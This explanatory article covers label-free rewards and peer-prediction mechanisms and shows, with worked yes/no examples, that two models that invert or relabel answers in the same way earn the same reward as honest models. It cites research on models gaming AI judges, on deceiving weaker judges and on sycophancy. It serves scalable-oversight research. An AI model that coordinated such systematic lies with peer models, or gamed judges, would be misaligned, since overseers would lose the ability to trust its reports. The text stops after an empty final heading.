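# Why label-free rewards for informativeness can be maximized by consistent systematic lies

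## What rewards without labels measure

A label-free reward is a score for an AI system's answer, computed without knowing the correct answer. It is based on comparing the answer with other answers, which may come from a second model, from the same model on another attempt, or from the same model answering related questions. Developers use these scores to rank language models and to train them by making high-scoring answers more likely.

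Label-free rewards measure how well answers fit together. The method often works because true answers fit together. But false answers also fit together if they are all false in the same way, so two models that always swap yes and no can earn exactly the same reward as two honest models.

### Why do without correct answers

Scoring an answer ordinarily requires a gold label, which is a correct answer from a source independent of the system under test. Gold labels for school arithmetic cost almost nothing, but labels for legal questions require paying lawyers. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Some answers take many hours to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a language model that answers yes or no for each of a set of laws,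 where an expert could check an answer only by reading the documents carefully. If that took ten hours, checking one answer would cost $4,000 at the recruiters' rate.

The expert can also be worse than the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. They were right about 60% of the time. A language model working from labels it had generated itself reached 80%. The researchers could measure the difference because the bloggers had stated their gender, but most tasks beyond human ability have no such record.

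A cheaper alternative to the expert is a judge, a language model that accepts or rejects an answer without an answer key. Such judges become unreliable when a model trains against them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning switched on, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly a tenth, so the larger gap applies to a model working near the limit of its ability. However, that is also when an overseer most needs help. Adding judges did not solve the problem, since a panel from three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still passed 55% of the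 wrong ones.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against small judges earned increasingly high rewards from those judges, but their scores from a much larger reference judge eventually fell. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found that judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to twenty times their size.

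In Zhou's experiments, the judge did improve when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, accepting 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. This makes the judge a second respondent and rewards the candidate for agreeing with it. Zhou bounds the rate of wrong acceptances by the second respondent's own error rate, so the protection holds as long as that respondent solves the problem and reports what it finds. If the second respondent is also trained on the same reward, the reward does not ensure that it reports honestly.

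### Signals, reports and an overseer

Economists faced this problem before AI developers did, in surveys and product reviews, where nobody can verify what people say. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes the situation in a way that also applies to language models. Each question has a hidden true answer. Each reporter, human or machine, has a private signal, which is what it has observed or concluded about the answer, and uses some rule to turn that signal into a report. The overseer, who sets the reward, sees only the reports and interprets them in their ordinary meaning.

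Truth-telling passes the private signal on unchanged. A relabelling, which Kong and Schoenebeck call a permutation strategy, exchanges the possible answers one for one. In their example, a reviewer reports "good" whenever the signal is "bad" and "bad" whenever it is "good". Qiu and colleagues use nearly the same scheme for language models, writing A* for a model's private answer and σ(A*) for a deceptive report, where σ is any transformation that changes something. A systematic lie is a report produced by applying a fixed relabelling to the private signal, whatever the cause or motive.

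The private signal is something of an idealization for a language model. Nobody can look it up directly, and on some questions a model may have no settled answer before it produces one. The idealization is still useful because it distinguishes the information a model could have given the overseer from the information it gave.

The example throughout is a set of 100 yes/no questions, half with the true answer yes and half with the true answer no. Two models answer every question, and each is right 80% of the time, whichever the true answer is. Their errors are independent given the true answer, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. On average, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, so they agree on 68, compared with 50 if each answered by flipping a coin.

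If both models invert every answer, each is now wrong on 80 questions out of 100, but they still agree and differ on the same questions as before. One model's report therefore predicts the other's equally well. The number of yeses also stays the same, because yes and no were equally common to begin with. The overseer's record of paired reports looks statistically the same in both cases, so no calculation on that record alone can tell whether the answers were inverted.

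Reports are informative to the extent that someone who knew how to read them could work out the truth from them, and correct to the extent that they are true in their ordinary meaning. Someone who knows about the inversion can reverse each report and be right 80 times in 100, the same as with honest models. The overseer does not know about it, takes the reports at face value, and is right only 20 times in 100, which is worse than guessing at random.

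### Other ways for reports to be wrong

Most label-free rewards were designed to address reporting failures other than inversion. The table shows several of these rewards applied to the same 100 questions. The last column gives the number of questions a reader could answer correctly from one model's report if they knew the models' rule.

| What both models do | Each model is right on | The two agree on | An informed reader is right on |
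|---|---|---|---|
| Report their signals, with independent errors | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| Invert their signals | 20 | 68 | 80 |
| Toss separate coins | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always answer yes | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Report their signals, with the same 20 errors | 80 | 100 | 80 |

Coin-tossing destroys information and lowers agreement, so almost any reward for fit will penalize it. Giving the same answer every time is harder to deal with because it carries no information but produces perfect agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck name collusion on random or identical responses as one of the two main challenges of their field, and much of the mathematics of label-free rewards exists to prevent it. A reward that prevents this collusion rules out uninformative reports, but it does not necessarily rule out inverted reports, which still carry information.

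In the last row, both models honestly report their conclusions, but on each of 20 questions they have reached the same wrong one. A systematic lie follows one rule on every question, so a reader who learns the rule can undo it. Knowing the models' reporting rule doesn't help with an honest shared mistake, because the error is in the signal itself. The shared mistakes look like success to the overseer because agreement rises from 68 to 100, even though neither model has become more accurate.

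Models often make the same mistakes, so the running example's assumption of independent errors is generous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models that both erred at random would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. The actual models did so substantially more often, and one pair of closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the items.

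The size of the effect follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 0.2, as in the running example, the share is 4% if errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 in the text outputs of open-weight models, which would double the share to 8%.

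### The families of reward

Label-free rewards fall into a few families, according to the kind of fit that they pay for.

An agreement reward scores a report by whether it matches a peer's report or the most common answer among many samples from one model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey training methods built on the majority answer and note that the majority answer gives no independent guarantee of correctness. In the running example, an agreement reward penalizes a lone inverter because agreement drops from 68 questions to 32, but agreement returns to 68 when both reporters invert their answers.

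Mutual-information rewards score a reporter by how much its reports reduce uncertainty about a peer's reports, measured over many questions. A constant answer reduces no uncertainty and scores zero. Kong and Schoenebeck built a general theory of such rewards. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) applies the idea to language models by asking an evaluator whether two responses come from the same source, rather than which response is better. In the paper's formal model, the overseer has only a table of how often each pair of reports occurs, with the row and column names removed, so the scoring cannot use the fact that "yes" means yes. Peer prediction is the older and broader term for scoring a report by its relation to other reports on the same question. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, a separate language model tries to predict one participant's answer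 from another's.

A logical-consistency reward is higher when a single model's answers to related questions don't contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, but a model that accepts only the second is consistent even though it is wrong.

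Wen and colleagues define mutual predictability as a score for a whole set of labels on different questions. The score is high if a pretrained model, one trained on a large body of text but not trained further for the task, can infer each label from all the others. Giving every question the same label also scores well, so Wen and colleagues add simple consistency rules to exclude that solution.

None of these quantities is correctness. As Africa and Mani (2026) write in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, "consistency is not the same as correctness". They applied seven consistency methods to models with implanted faults, and the methods generally reduced some faults but strengthened sycophancy, the tendency to confirm whatever the user believes.

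Label-free training can still produce true answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists several methods that have matched training on gold labels while using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model. It calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, which suggests that the information the reward lacks may come from pretraining, which already provides a great deal of information about how people use words like "true".

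Telling truth from consistent lies can require very little outside information. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to sort statements into two groups without labels. The sorting doesn't show which group is true, so they chose the assignment that scored better against the correct answers. For yes/no questions, that choice takes one bit of information, but with four possible answers there are 24 ways to match reports to meanings.

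That bit cannot come from the reports in the running example, because they look the same either way. Kong and Schoenebeck proved more generally that if a reward makes honesty the best reply to honesty and uses no advance knowledge of how likely the different signals are, it cannot guarantee honest reporters a strictly higher reward than reporters who relabel. An overseer who wants correct reports therefore needs extra information that makes the truthful report score higher than its relabelled versions. This might be a few gold labels, a known base rate of yes answers, or the existing habits of a pretrained model.

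## Why mutual information does not change when reports are relabelled

Mutual information compares two tables. The first shows how often each pair of reports actually occurs. The second shows how often each pair would occur if the two reporters kept their overall shares of yes and no but answered independently. For reports X and Y, the formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of answers, where p(x,y) is the frequency of a pair and p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the individual answers x and y. The result, in bits, is zero for independent reports and at most one for reports on yes/no questions.

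In the running example, two honest models both say yes on 34% of questions and both say no on another 34%. The first says yes and the second no on 16%, and the reverse happens on the remaining 16%. Each model says yes half the time, so independent answers would put 25% in each of the four cells. The mutual information is therefore

2 × 0.34 × log₂(0.34/0.25) + 2 × 0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.302 − 0.206 = 0.096 bits.

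If both models invert their reports, the yes-yes and no-no cells swap. Both contain 0.34, so the table stays the same. If only one model inverts its reports, agreements become disagreements and vice versa, so the 0.34s and 0.16s swap. The sum then has the same four terms in a different order and is still 0.096 bits, although the agreement rate has dropped from 68% to 32%.

Plain agreement does penalize a lone inverter, but it can also reward following the majority over telling the truth. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that it favours truthful reports if a reporter's own answer is also the one its peer will most probably give. That condition holds in the running example, but it would fail if 90 of the 100 true answers were yes. A model whose private signal was no would then expect its peer to report no only 38% of the time, so it would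 get a higher expected reward by reporting yes. Mutual information removes this incentive to follow the majority, but it does not penalize the lone inverter.

The designers of these rewards had a reason to accept that limitation. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) considers restaurant reviewers, some of whom have opposite tastes. One reviewer's honest "like" then predicts the other's honest "dislike", so a reward set without information about their tastes has to be given for disagreement too. From the reports alone, an honest reviewer with opposite tastes looks the same as a reviewer with the same tastes who lies every time.

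### Processing a report cannot add information

By the data processing inequality, a reporter cannot raise mutual information with a peer's report by processing its own signal. If the reporter turns its private signal X into a report X′ by any rule, possibly a random one, that depends on the peer's report Y only through X, then I(X′;Y) is at most I(X;Y).

The proof counts the same information in two ways. Together, X and X′ reveal exactly I(X;Y) about Y, because X′ adds nothing for someone who already has X. In the other order, they reveal I(X′;Y) plus whatever X still adds for someone who already has X′. Writing that remainder as I(X;Y|X′) gives

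I(X′;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|X′).

The remainder is never negative, so processing the signal never increases mutual information. The remainder is zero for a relabelling, because anyone with the relabelled report can work out the signal.

Kong and Schoenebeck built their theory on this inequality. Every reporting rule processes a signal, so truth-telling earns at least as much as any other rule, whatever the peer does. But the same inequality implies that relabelling earns just as much as truth-telling. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves this without using any particular formula. Relabelling is a form of processing, so it cannot raise the reward. Undoing the relabelling is also a form of processing, so it cannot raise the reward either, and the two rewards must be equal.

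A better formula won't help. If processing the reports can never increase the reward, whatever the joint table, then relabelled reports must get the same reward as truthful ones. Yes/no questions therefore have two reporting rules with the same reward, including truthful reporting, and questions with four possible answers have 24.

### Total variation and determinants

Kong and Schoenebeck cover a whole family of measures called f-mutual information. Each measure uses a convex function f, one whose graph never bends downwards, with f(1) = 0. The measure is

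Σ p(x,y) f( p(x)p(y) / p(x,y) ).

Choosing f(t) = −log₂ t gives Claude Shannon's usual formula. Choosing f(t) = |t − 1| gives total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between the two tables. In the running example, each of the four cells differs from 0.25 by 0.09, so the total is 0.36. It remains 0.36 if one or both models invert.

The data processing inequality holds for the whole family because processing mixes the cells of both tables in the same proportions, so the ratio in each new cell is a weighted average of old ratios. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values, so the total cannot rise.

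Determinant mutual information, which Kong introduced in 2019, works differently. It treats the joint table as a matrix and takes the absolute value of its determinant. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. The running example gives

0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09.

If one model inverts its reports, the determinant changes from 0.09 to −0.09. If both do, the sign changes twice and the determinant is 0.09 again, so the absolute value is the same in every case.

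Any reporting rule can be represented by a matrix T whose entries are the probabilities of giving each report for each signal. Applying the rule multiplies the determinant by det T. The absolute value of det T is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if T is a relabelling. Any other rule therefore shrinks the reward by a known factor, unless the determinant was already zero.

An overseer can calculate such a reward from a short list of questions by splitting them into two batches, making a table for each batch that counts each pair of answers, and multiplying the determinants of the two tables. Kong gives an example with 11 yes/no questions and two people who mostly disagree. The determinants are −6 and −4, so each person earns 24. If one of them had inverted every answer, the determinants would have been 6 and 4, and the payment would have been the same.

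### Noise and merged answers

These measures do penalize a reporter who adds noise. The table shows the effect when one model in the running example inverts each answer with a fixed probability and the other stays honest.

| Chance that one model inverts an answer | Agreement | Shannon mutual information (bits) | Total variation | Size of determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0.096 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
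| 10% | 64.4% | 0.061 | 0.288 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 35.6% | 0.061 | 0.288 | 0.072 |
| 100% | 32% | 0.096 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Inverting one answer in ten reduces the Shannon reward by over a third. But the reward rises again once more than half the answers are inverted, so a model that inverts 90% of its answers would get a higher reward by inverting all of them. The three measures therefore penalize inconsistent lying, and only agreement keeps falling as the lies become more frequent.

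A reporter can also lose information by merging answers. Suppose a model can say "certainly", "probably" or "no". It says "certainly" on a quarter of the questions, and its peer says yes to 90% of those. It says "probably" on another quarter, and the peer says yes to 60%. It says "no" on the remaining half, and the peer says yes to 25%. If the model replaces both "certainly" and "probably" with "yes", the Shannon mutual information between its answers and the peer's falls from 0.234 to 0.189 bits.

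That loss occurs because "certainly" and "probably" implied different forecasts of the peer's answer. If the peer had said yes 75% of the time after either one, merging them would have caused no loss. Kong's 2026 paper proves that this holds for every measure that obeys the inequality, because randomly splitting the merged answer in the right proportions would restore the original table. With Shannon mutual information, a distortion lowers the reward exactly when it mixes signals that imply different forecasts of the peer's answer.

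Total variation, by contrast, stays at 0.5 in the example whether or not the model merges the two answers, because both make a yes from the peer more likely than usual. The function |t − 1| is straight on each side of 1, so averaging two ratios on the same side does not lower the reward. Kong and Schoenebeck accordingly prove strict penalties only for functions that curve everywhere, and only for joint tables in which every cell has a different ratio. The condition on tables is sufficient but not necessary. The running example fails it because both agreement cells have the same ratio, yet noise still lowers its Shannon reward.

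The determinant has a different problem, because with three or more possible answers it can be zero even when the reports are related. Kong gives a three-by-three table whose rows are in the proportions (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The third row is the average of the other two, which makes the determinant zero. Honest reporters with this table would earn the same as reporters who answered at random.

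A measure can violate the data processing inequality and still give truthful and relabelled reports the same score. The same paper discusses one such measure, quadratic mutual information, which adds up the squared differences between the two tables. Relabelling only moves these differences to other cells, so the total stays the same. But in one of Kong's examples, a reporter who merges two of three answers raises its reward from 1/12 to 1/9, which violates the inequality. An overseer who used this measure would reward a loss of information and still could not penalize systematic lies.

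### Lies that differ from question to question

So far each model has applied one rule to every question. Kong's 2019 paper assumes this explicitly and says it is reasonable when people receive the questions in independent random orders, because they then can't coordinate on, say, lying about every second question. Random order gives less protection with language models, because two copies of one model could both invert their answers to every question about a topic such as financial liabilities, whatever order the questions came in.

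Suppose both models in the running example invert their answers on the same subset of questions. On each of these questions, this swaps yes-yes with no-no and yes-no with no-yes. The two pairs in each swap were equally likely, so the probabilities for that question don't change. The overseer's record of reports therefore has the same probability distribution whichever subset the models invert, and every reward calculated from that record has the same average.

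If each model had to follow a single rule for all questions, the two models could share only two patterns, all honest and all inverted. If they can instead invert their answers on any subset of n questions, there are 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 questions. In roughly 96% of these, the models invert between 40 and 60 answers, so each model is right on between 44 and 56 questions on average. A reader who knew the subset could still be right on 80. All of these distortions preserve the reward, but most make informative reports about as accurate as coin tosses when taken at face value.

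The models generally have to invert the same subset of questions. If one model inverts a random half of the questions while the other stays honest, they agree on half of all questions, and mutual information over the whole set drops to zero. More generally, if each model inverts its own subset, their reward depends only on how many questions are inverted by exactly one model. They earn the full reward if that is true of none of the questions or all of them, and less in between.

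The problem can be worse when the true answers are not balanced between yes and no. Suppose 70 of the 100 true answers are yes. Two honest models still agree on 68% of questions, but their mutual information is only 0.074 bits, because both say yes more often than no and some of their agreement would occur by chance. If both then invert the same random half of the questions, their reports become balanced and their mutual information rises to 0.096 bits, so they earn a higher reward for the coordinated lie than for the truth. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, which assumes that a reporter's rule is connected to the peer's report only through the private signal. Here, the rule and the peer's report are also connected because both models invert the same questions.

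Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, found an even larger effect for the determinant reward. Two reporters answer four yes/no questions, split into two batches of two, and always receive the same private signal. If both are honest, a batch has a determinant of 1 when its two answers differ and 0 when they match. Each happens half the time, so the payment, which is the product of the two determinants, averages 1/4. But if both always report yes, no, yes, no, they earn 1 every time, even though their reports carry no information about the questions.

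The determinant reward does better if only one reporter departs from a single rule. Frongillo proves that if the peer applies one rule to every question, no strategy earns more than honesty, even if the reporter looks at all the questions before answering any. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. With yes/no questions, inverting the answers in both batches earns as much as being honest in both, but inverting only one batch makes the product of the determinants negative on average.

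With more possible answers, more ways of reporting tie with the truth. A relabelling is even or odd depending on how many two-answer swaps produce it, and an odd one reverses the sign of the determinant. Frongillo shows that a reporter can use different relabellings in the two batches and lose nothing, as long as both are even or both are odd. For example, it could tell the truth in the first batch and, in the second, report B for A, C for B and A for C. With four possible answers there are 288 such combinations, compared with 24 if the reporter had to use the same relabelling in both batches. When the two relabellings differ, a reader who used the first to interpret the second batch would misread it.

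### Estimating the reward from a limited number of questions

The calculations above used exact probabilities, but an overseer has only a finite list of paired reports. Putting the observed frequencies into Shannon's formula overestimates the mutual information on average. Over 100 balanced yes/no questions, two reporters who answer by tossing coins would score about 0.007 bits on average instead of zero, because chance makes some pairs of answers more common than others.

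No other scoring rule for a fixed number of questions removes this error exactly. Suppose the overseer sets a score in advance for every possible record of k pairs. The probability of a record is a product of k entries from the joint table, so the average score is a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries. It can't equal Shannon mutual information for every joint table, because Shannon's formula contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial.

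Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, worked out which rewards can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of questions. They required that independent reports earn zero on average and that processing the reports never raise the reward. With three questions or fewer, the only such reward is always zero on average. With four or five yes/no questions, the only possibilities are the squared determinant and its constant multiples.

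The reason for this minimum also explains why honest and inverted reports earn the same reward. For yes/no reports, the determinant is zero exactly when the reports are independent, so a polynomial that gives independent reports zero reward must contain the determinant as a factor. If it contained the determinant only once, the reward would change sign between reports that mostly agree and reports that mostly disagree, and one of the two would earn a negative reward. The two requirements rule out negative rewards, so the determinant must be squared, which requires a polynomial of degree four and therefore four questions. Squaring removes the determinant's sign, which distinguishes agreement from disagreement.

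With four questions, two reporters earn a reward of 8/3 if they agree on every question, saying yes to two and no to two. They also earn 8/3 if they disagree on every question, twice in each direction. They lose 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and they earn nothing otherwise. In the running example, the average reward is 0.13 whether neither, one or both of the models invert their answers.

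With six questions, other rewards are possible. Aznag and colleagues give an example that multiplies the squared determinant by a term that grows when one answer is more common than the other. That term uses the square of the difference between the shares of yes and no, so it also stays the same if a reporter swaps yes and no.

Kong's 2026 paper proves that if both reporters choose among n answers, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient, so ratings from one to ten need at least 20. If one reporter gives ratings from one to five and the other says yes or no, any reward that uses a fixed number of questions must pay the first reporter zero on average. Overseers can avoid these limits by letting the number of questions vary. Aznag and colleagues describe a reward that needs only three questions on average, but a reporter can sometimes increase its payment by giving answers that prolong the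 questioning.

Tables of counts are impractical for images or free text, where almost every report is unique. *Sample Elicitation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network to estimate f-divergences, the distances between distributions that f-mutual information is based on. Training searches for the scoring function that best separates samples from the two distributions. The paper's guarantee of truthful reporting is approximate, with an error that depends on how accurately the network estimates the distance. If every report is relabelled in the same way, a scoring function that first undoes the relabelling separates the samples equally well, so the exact distance stays the same. The new function could be harder for a real network to learn, and the resulting estimation error would then favour one labelling over another.

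More questions make an estimate more precise. If the overseer divides the 100 questions of the running example into 25 groups of four and averages the payments, the result is typically off by about 0.17 from the true value of 0.13. The best estimator that Aznag and colleagues derive uses all 100 questions together and reduces the typical error to about 0.07. With a million questions, the overseer would know the joint table almost exactly.

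Two inverting models have the same table as two honest ones, so an overseer who initially gave inversion a 10% chance should still give it a 10% chance after a million questions. If the models can also invert their answers to only some questions, each additional unlabelled question increases the uncertainty by doubling the number of inversion patterns that fit the reports equally well.

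## Joint relabelling as an equilibrium that pays as well as the truth

Peer prediction treats reporters as players in a game, each choosing a rule for turning private signals into reports. The designer looks for rewards that make honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning that no reporter can gain by being the only one to depart from it. A game can have several equilibria, so designers also want the honest one to earn the highest reward. Over two decades they largely managed to make honesty more rewarding than guessing or giving empty answers, but not more rewarding than having all reporters relabel their answers in the same way, and a short proof shows why.

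### Scoring what a report implies about a peer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced the peer-prediction method, which gave the field its name. Each rater reports only an answer. The overseer calculates the probabilities that someone who holds that answer should assign to another rater's possible answers, then scores this forecast against the other rater's report. The scoring uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real probabilities. One such rule sets the score to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome.

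In the running example, a model whose signal is yes should expect its peer to say yes 68% of the time. If both models are honest, the logarithmic rule gives each an average score of −0.90 bits, where zero is perfect. If only one inverts its answers, it gets −1.30, so honesty is an equilibrium. If both invert, each gets −0.90 again. If both always say yes, each gets −0.56, which is better than the honest score, and neither can raise its score by changing only its own answers.

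The overseer also has to know the joint table of signals in advance to calculate the 68%. Much of the later research tries to remove this requirement, as well as the uninformative equilibria that earn higher rewards than truthful reporting.

Plain agreement rewards need no such table, but they may not make honesty an equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, give an example with a hidden symbol that is A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. One player always knows the symbol. The other gets a clue that proves it is B in 25% of cases and otherwise leaves A slightly more likely, at 53%. If the second player is honest, they still answer A 58% of the time when the symbol is B, so the first player does better by saying A even then. The second player's best reply is to always say A too, although B is more common and the first player knows the symbol.

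Waggoner and Chen also prove that a reward cannot make honesty strictly better than dishonesty in every possible case unless it depends on how the players' information is related. In their proof, an expert's peers know nothing relevant. The peers report the same way whatever the truth is, so a report that is best for the expert in one situation is best in all of them. Any reward that makes honesty strictly best must therefore rely on some knowledge of the reporters' information or on an assumption that their signals are related in a particular way.

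### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, which uses respondents' predictions in place of the overseer's knowledge of the joint table. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. MIT's project page *Bayesian truth serum* describes these predictions as a way for respondents to reveal what they know about other people's knowledge.

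A respondent who gives answer k earns

log₂(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log₂(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the actual share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive weight. The first term, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The sum after α is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

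The information score favours honesty because people have reason to expect their own opinion to be more common than others predict. Suppose a large group answers a question from the running example, and each person is right with probability 80%. People whose signal is yes predict 68% yes answers, and people whose signal is no predict 32%. If the true answer is yes, 80% of the group say yes, but the geometric mean of their predictions is 58%. Saying yes then earns 0.45 bits and saying no earns −0.90. Before seeing the results, someone with a yes signal expects 0.18 bits from saying yes and −0.63 from saying no.

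The prediction score averages −0.18 for honest respondents, so their total is 0.18 × (1 − α). If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will say yes, both terms of their total are zero. Honest respondents therefore score higher than these colluders if α is below 1.

In a joint inversion, all respondents swap yes and no in their answers. They also have to swap them in their predictions, because they would otherwise lose points on the prediction score. The actual and predicted shares of yes and no are then swapped too, so every respondent gets the same total score as before.

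Prelec's guarantee assumes a very large group of similar respondents whose signals are independent given the truth. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023) describes rewards that work for three people with different kinds of information. In one of them, Alice predicts Bob's answer, then revises her prediction after seeing Chloe's answer. Bob earns the amount by which the revision improves the prediction's logarithmic score. With three honest models from the running example, if Alice's signal is yes, she predicts a 68% chance that Bob says yes, then raises it to 76% if Chloe says yes or lowers it to 50% if Chloe says no. Bob earns 0.049 bits on average. If all three models invert, yes and no swap places in Alice's predictions, and Bob still earns 0.049 bits on average.

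### Surprisingly popular answers

The overseer can also use the comparison between actual and predicted shares to choose an answer. Prelec and two colleagues later proposed selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it isn't the most popular. This "surprisingly popular" rule can find the truth when most honest respondents are wrong.

Suppose a large group has to say whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 65% say yes. The capital is Canberra. Suppose also that people know 85% would say yes if yes were right, and 65% would say yes if it were wrong. Before thinking about the question, they consider both cases equally likely. Yes voters then predict that 76% of the group will say yes, and no voters predict 71%. The average prediction is 74% for yes and 26% for no. The answer no actually gets 35%, which is more than predicted, so the rule correctly selects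 it.

A majority vote would have failed here because it doesn't use what the minority knows about the majority. People who know that Australia's capital is Canberra also know that many others will say Sydney, while people who believe it is Sydney have less reason to expect disagreement.

If everyone inverts both their answers and their predictions, the actual share of yes becomes 35% and the predicted share becomes 26%. The rule then selects yes, which is the wrong answer. The rule can correct an honest shared mistake because respondents' predictions contain information that their votes lack, but a joint relabelling changes both together.

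### Comparing answers across questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) asked each reporter several similar questions instead of asking for predictions. Their reward adds 1 if two reporters give the same answer to one question and subtracts 1 if one reporter's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. The subtraction corrects for agreement that would occur by chance.

Two honest models in the running example agree on the same question 68% of the time and on different questions 50% of the time, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two models that always answer yes each earn 1 − 1 = 0. If one model inverts its answers and the other doesn't, each earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. If both invert their answers, each earns 0.18 again.

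*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that only honesty and a shared relabelling can earn the maximum. The proof starts from a table of how much more often each pair of signals occurs than it would by chance. In the running example, this is 0.09 in the two agreement cells and −0.09 in the two disagreement cells. The average reward is the sum of the cells in which the two strategies produce matching reports. Honest reporters collect every agreement cell and no disagreement cell, which gives the highest possible total. If the two reporters use different rules, they miss an agreement cell. If they share a rule that merges two signals into one report, they add a negative cell. A shared relabelling does neither, so it collects the same cells as honesty.

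The proof works if each signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. That holds for questions such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but often fails for grades. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5 has reason to expect a peer to give 1, 2 or 3. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. Where it fails, graders can earn more by agreeing to merge neighbouring grades than by grading honestly.

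Shnayder and colleagues propose a reward that counts two reports as matching whenever the corresponding signals are positively correlated, even if the reports differ. Graders then can't increase their reward by merging grades, although merging sometimes doesn't lower it either.

The overseer has to know which signals are positively correlated, and this knowledge keeps some relabellings from earning the maximum reward. Take a five-point scale on which only equal and neighbouring grades are positively correlated. Five grades allow 120 shared relabellings, including honesty. Only honesty and a reversal of the scale keep neighbouring grades next to each other, so only these two earn the maximum. But Shnayder and colleagues also describe a version in which the overseer estimates the correlations from the reports. If the graders relabel, the overseer estimates relabelled correlations, and with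 enough questions all 120 relabellings earn the same reward.

### What the guarantees promise

Designers use several similar terms for these results. The table gives their meanings and the relabellings that each one allows.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Relabellings that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Honesty is the best reply to honest peers. | A shared relabelling can earn as much as honesty, or more. |
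| Informed truthful | Nothing pays more than honesty, and reports that ignore the signal pay strictly less. | Any relabelling can tie, as can some rules that merge signals. |
| Strongly truthful | Honesty pays strictly more than everything except a shared relabelling. | Everyone can apply the same relabelling and tie. |
| Dominantly truthful | Honesty is a best reply whatever rule the peer follows. | A reporter can relabel alone and tie. |

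Terminology varies a little. Shnayder and colleagues compare honesty with every pair of strategies, while the 2023 paper on three reporters compares it only with other equilibria. Kong calls the determinant reward's guarantee "dominantly truthful."

The word "truthful" in these terms describes what a reporter has reason to do, given certain beliefs about its peers. Even if a reward is strongly truthful, an overseer cannot conclude that the reports with the maximum reward are true.

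### Why no reward can always favour the truth

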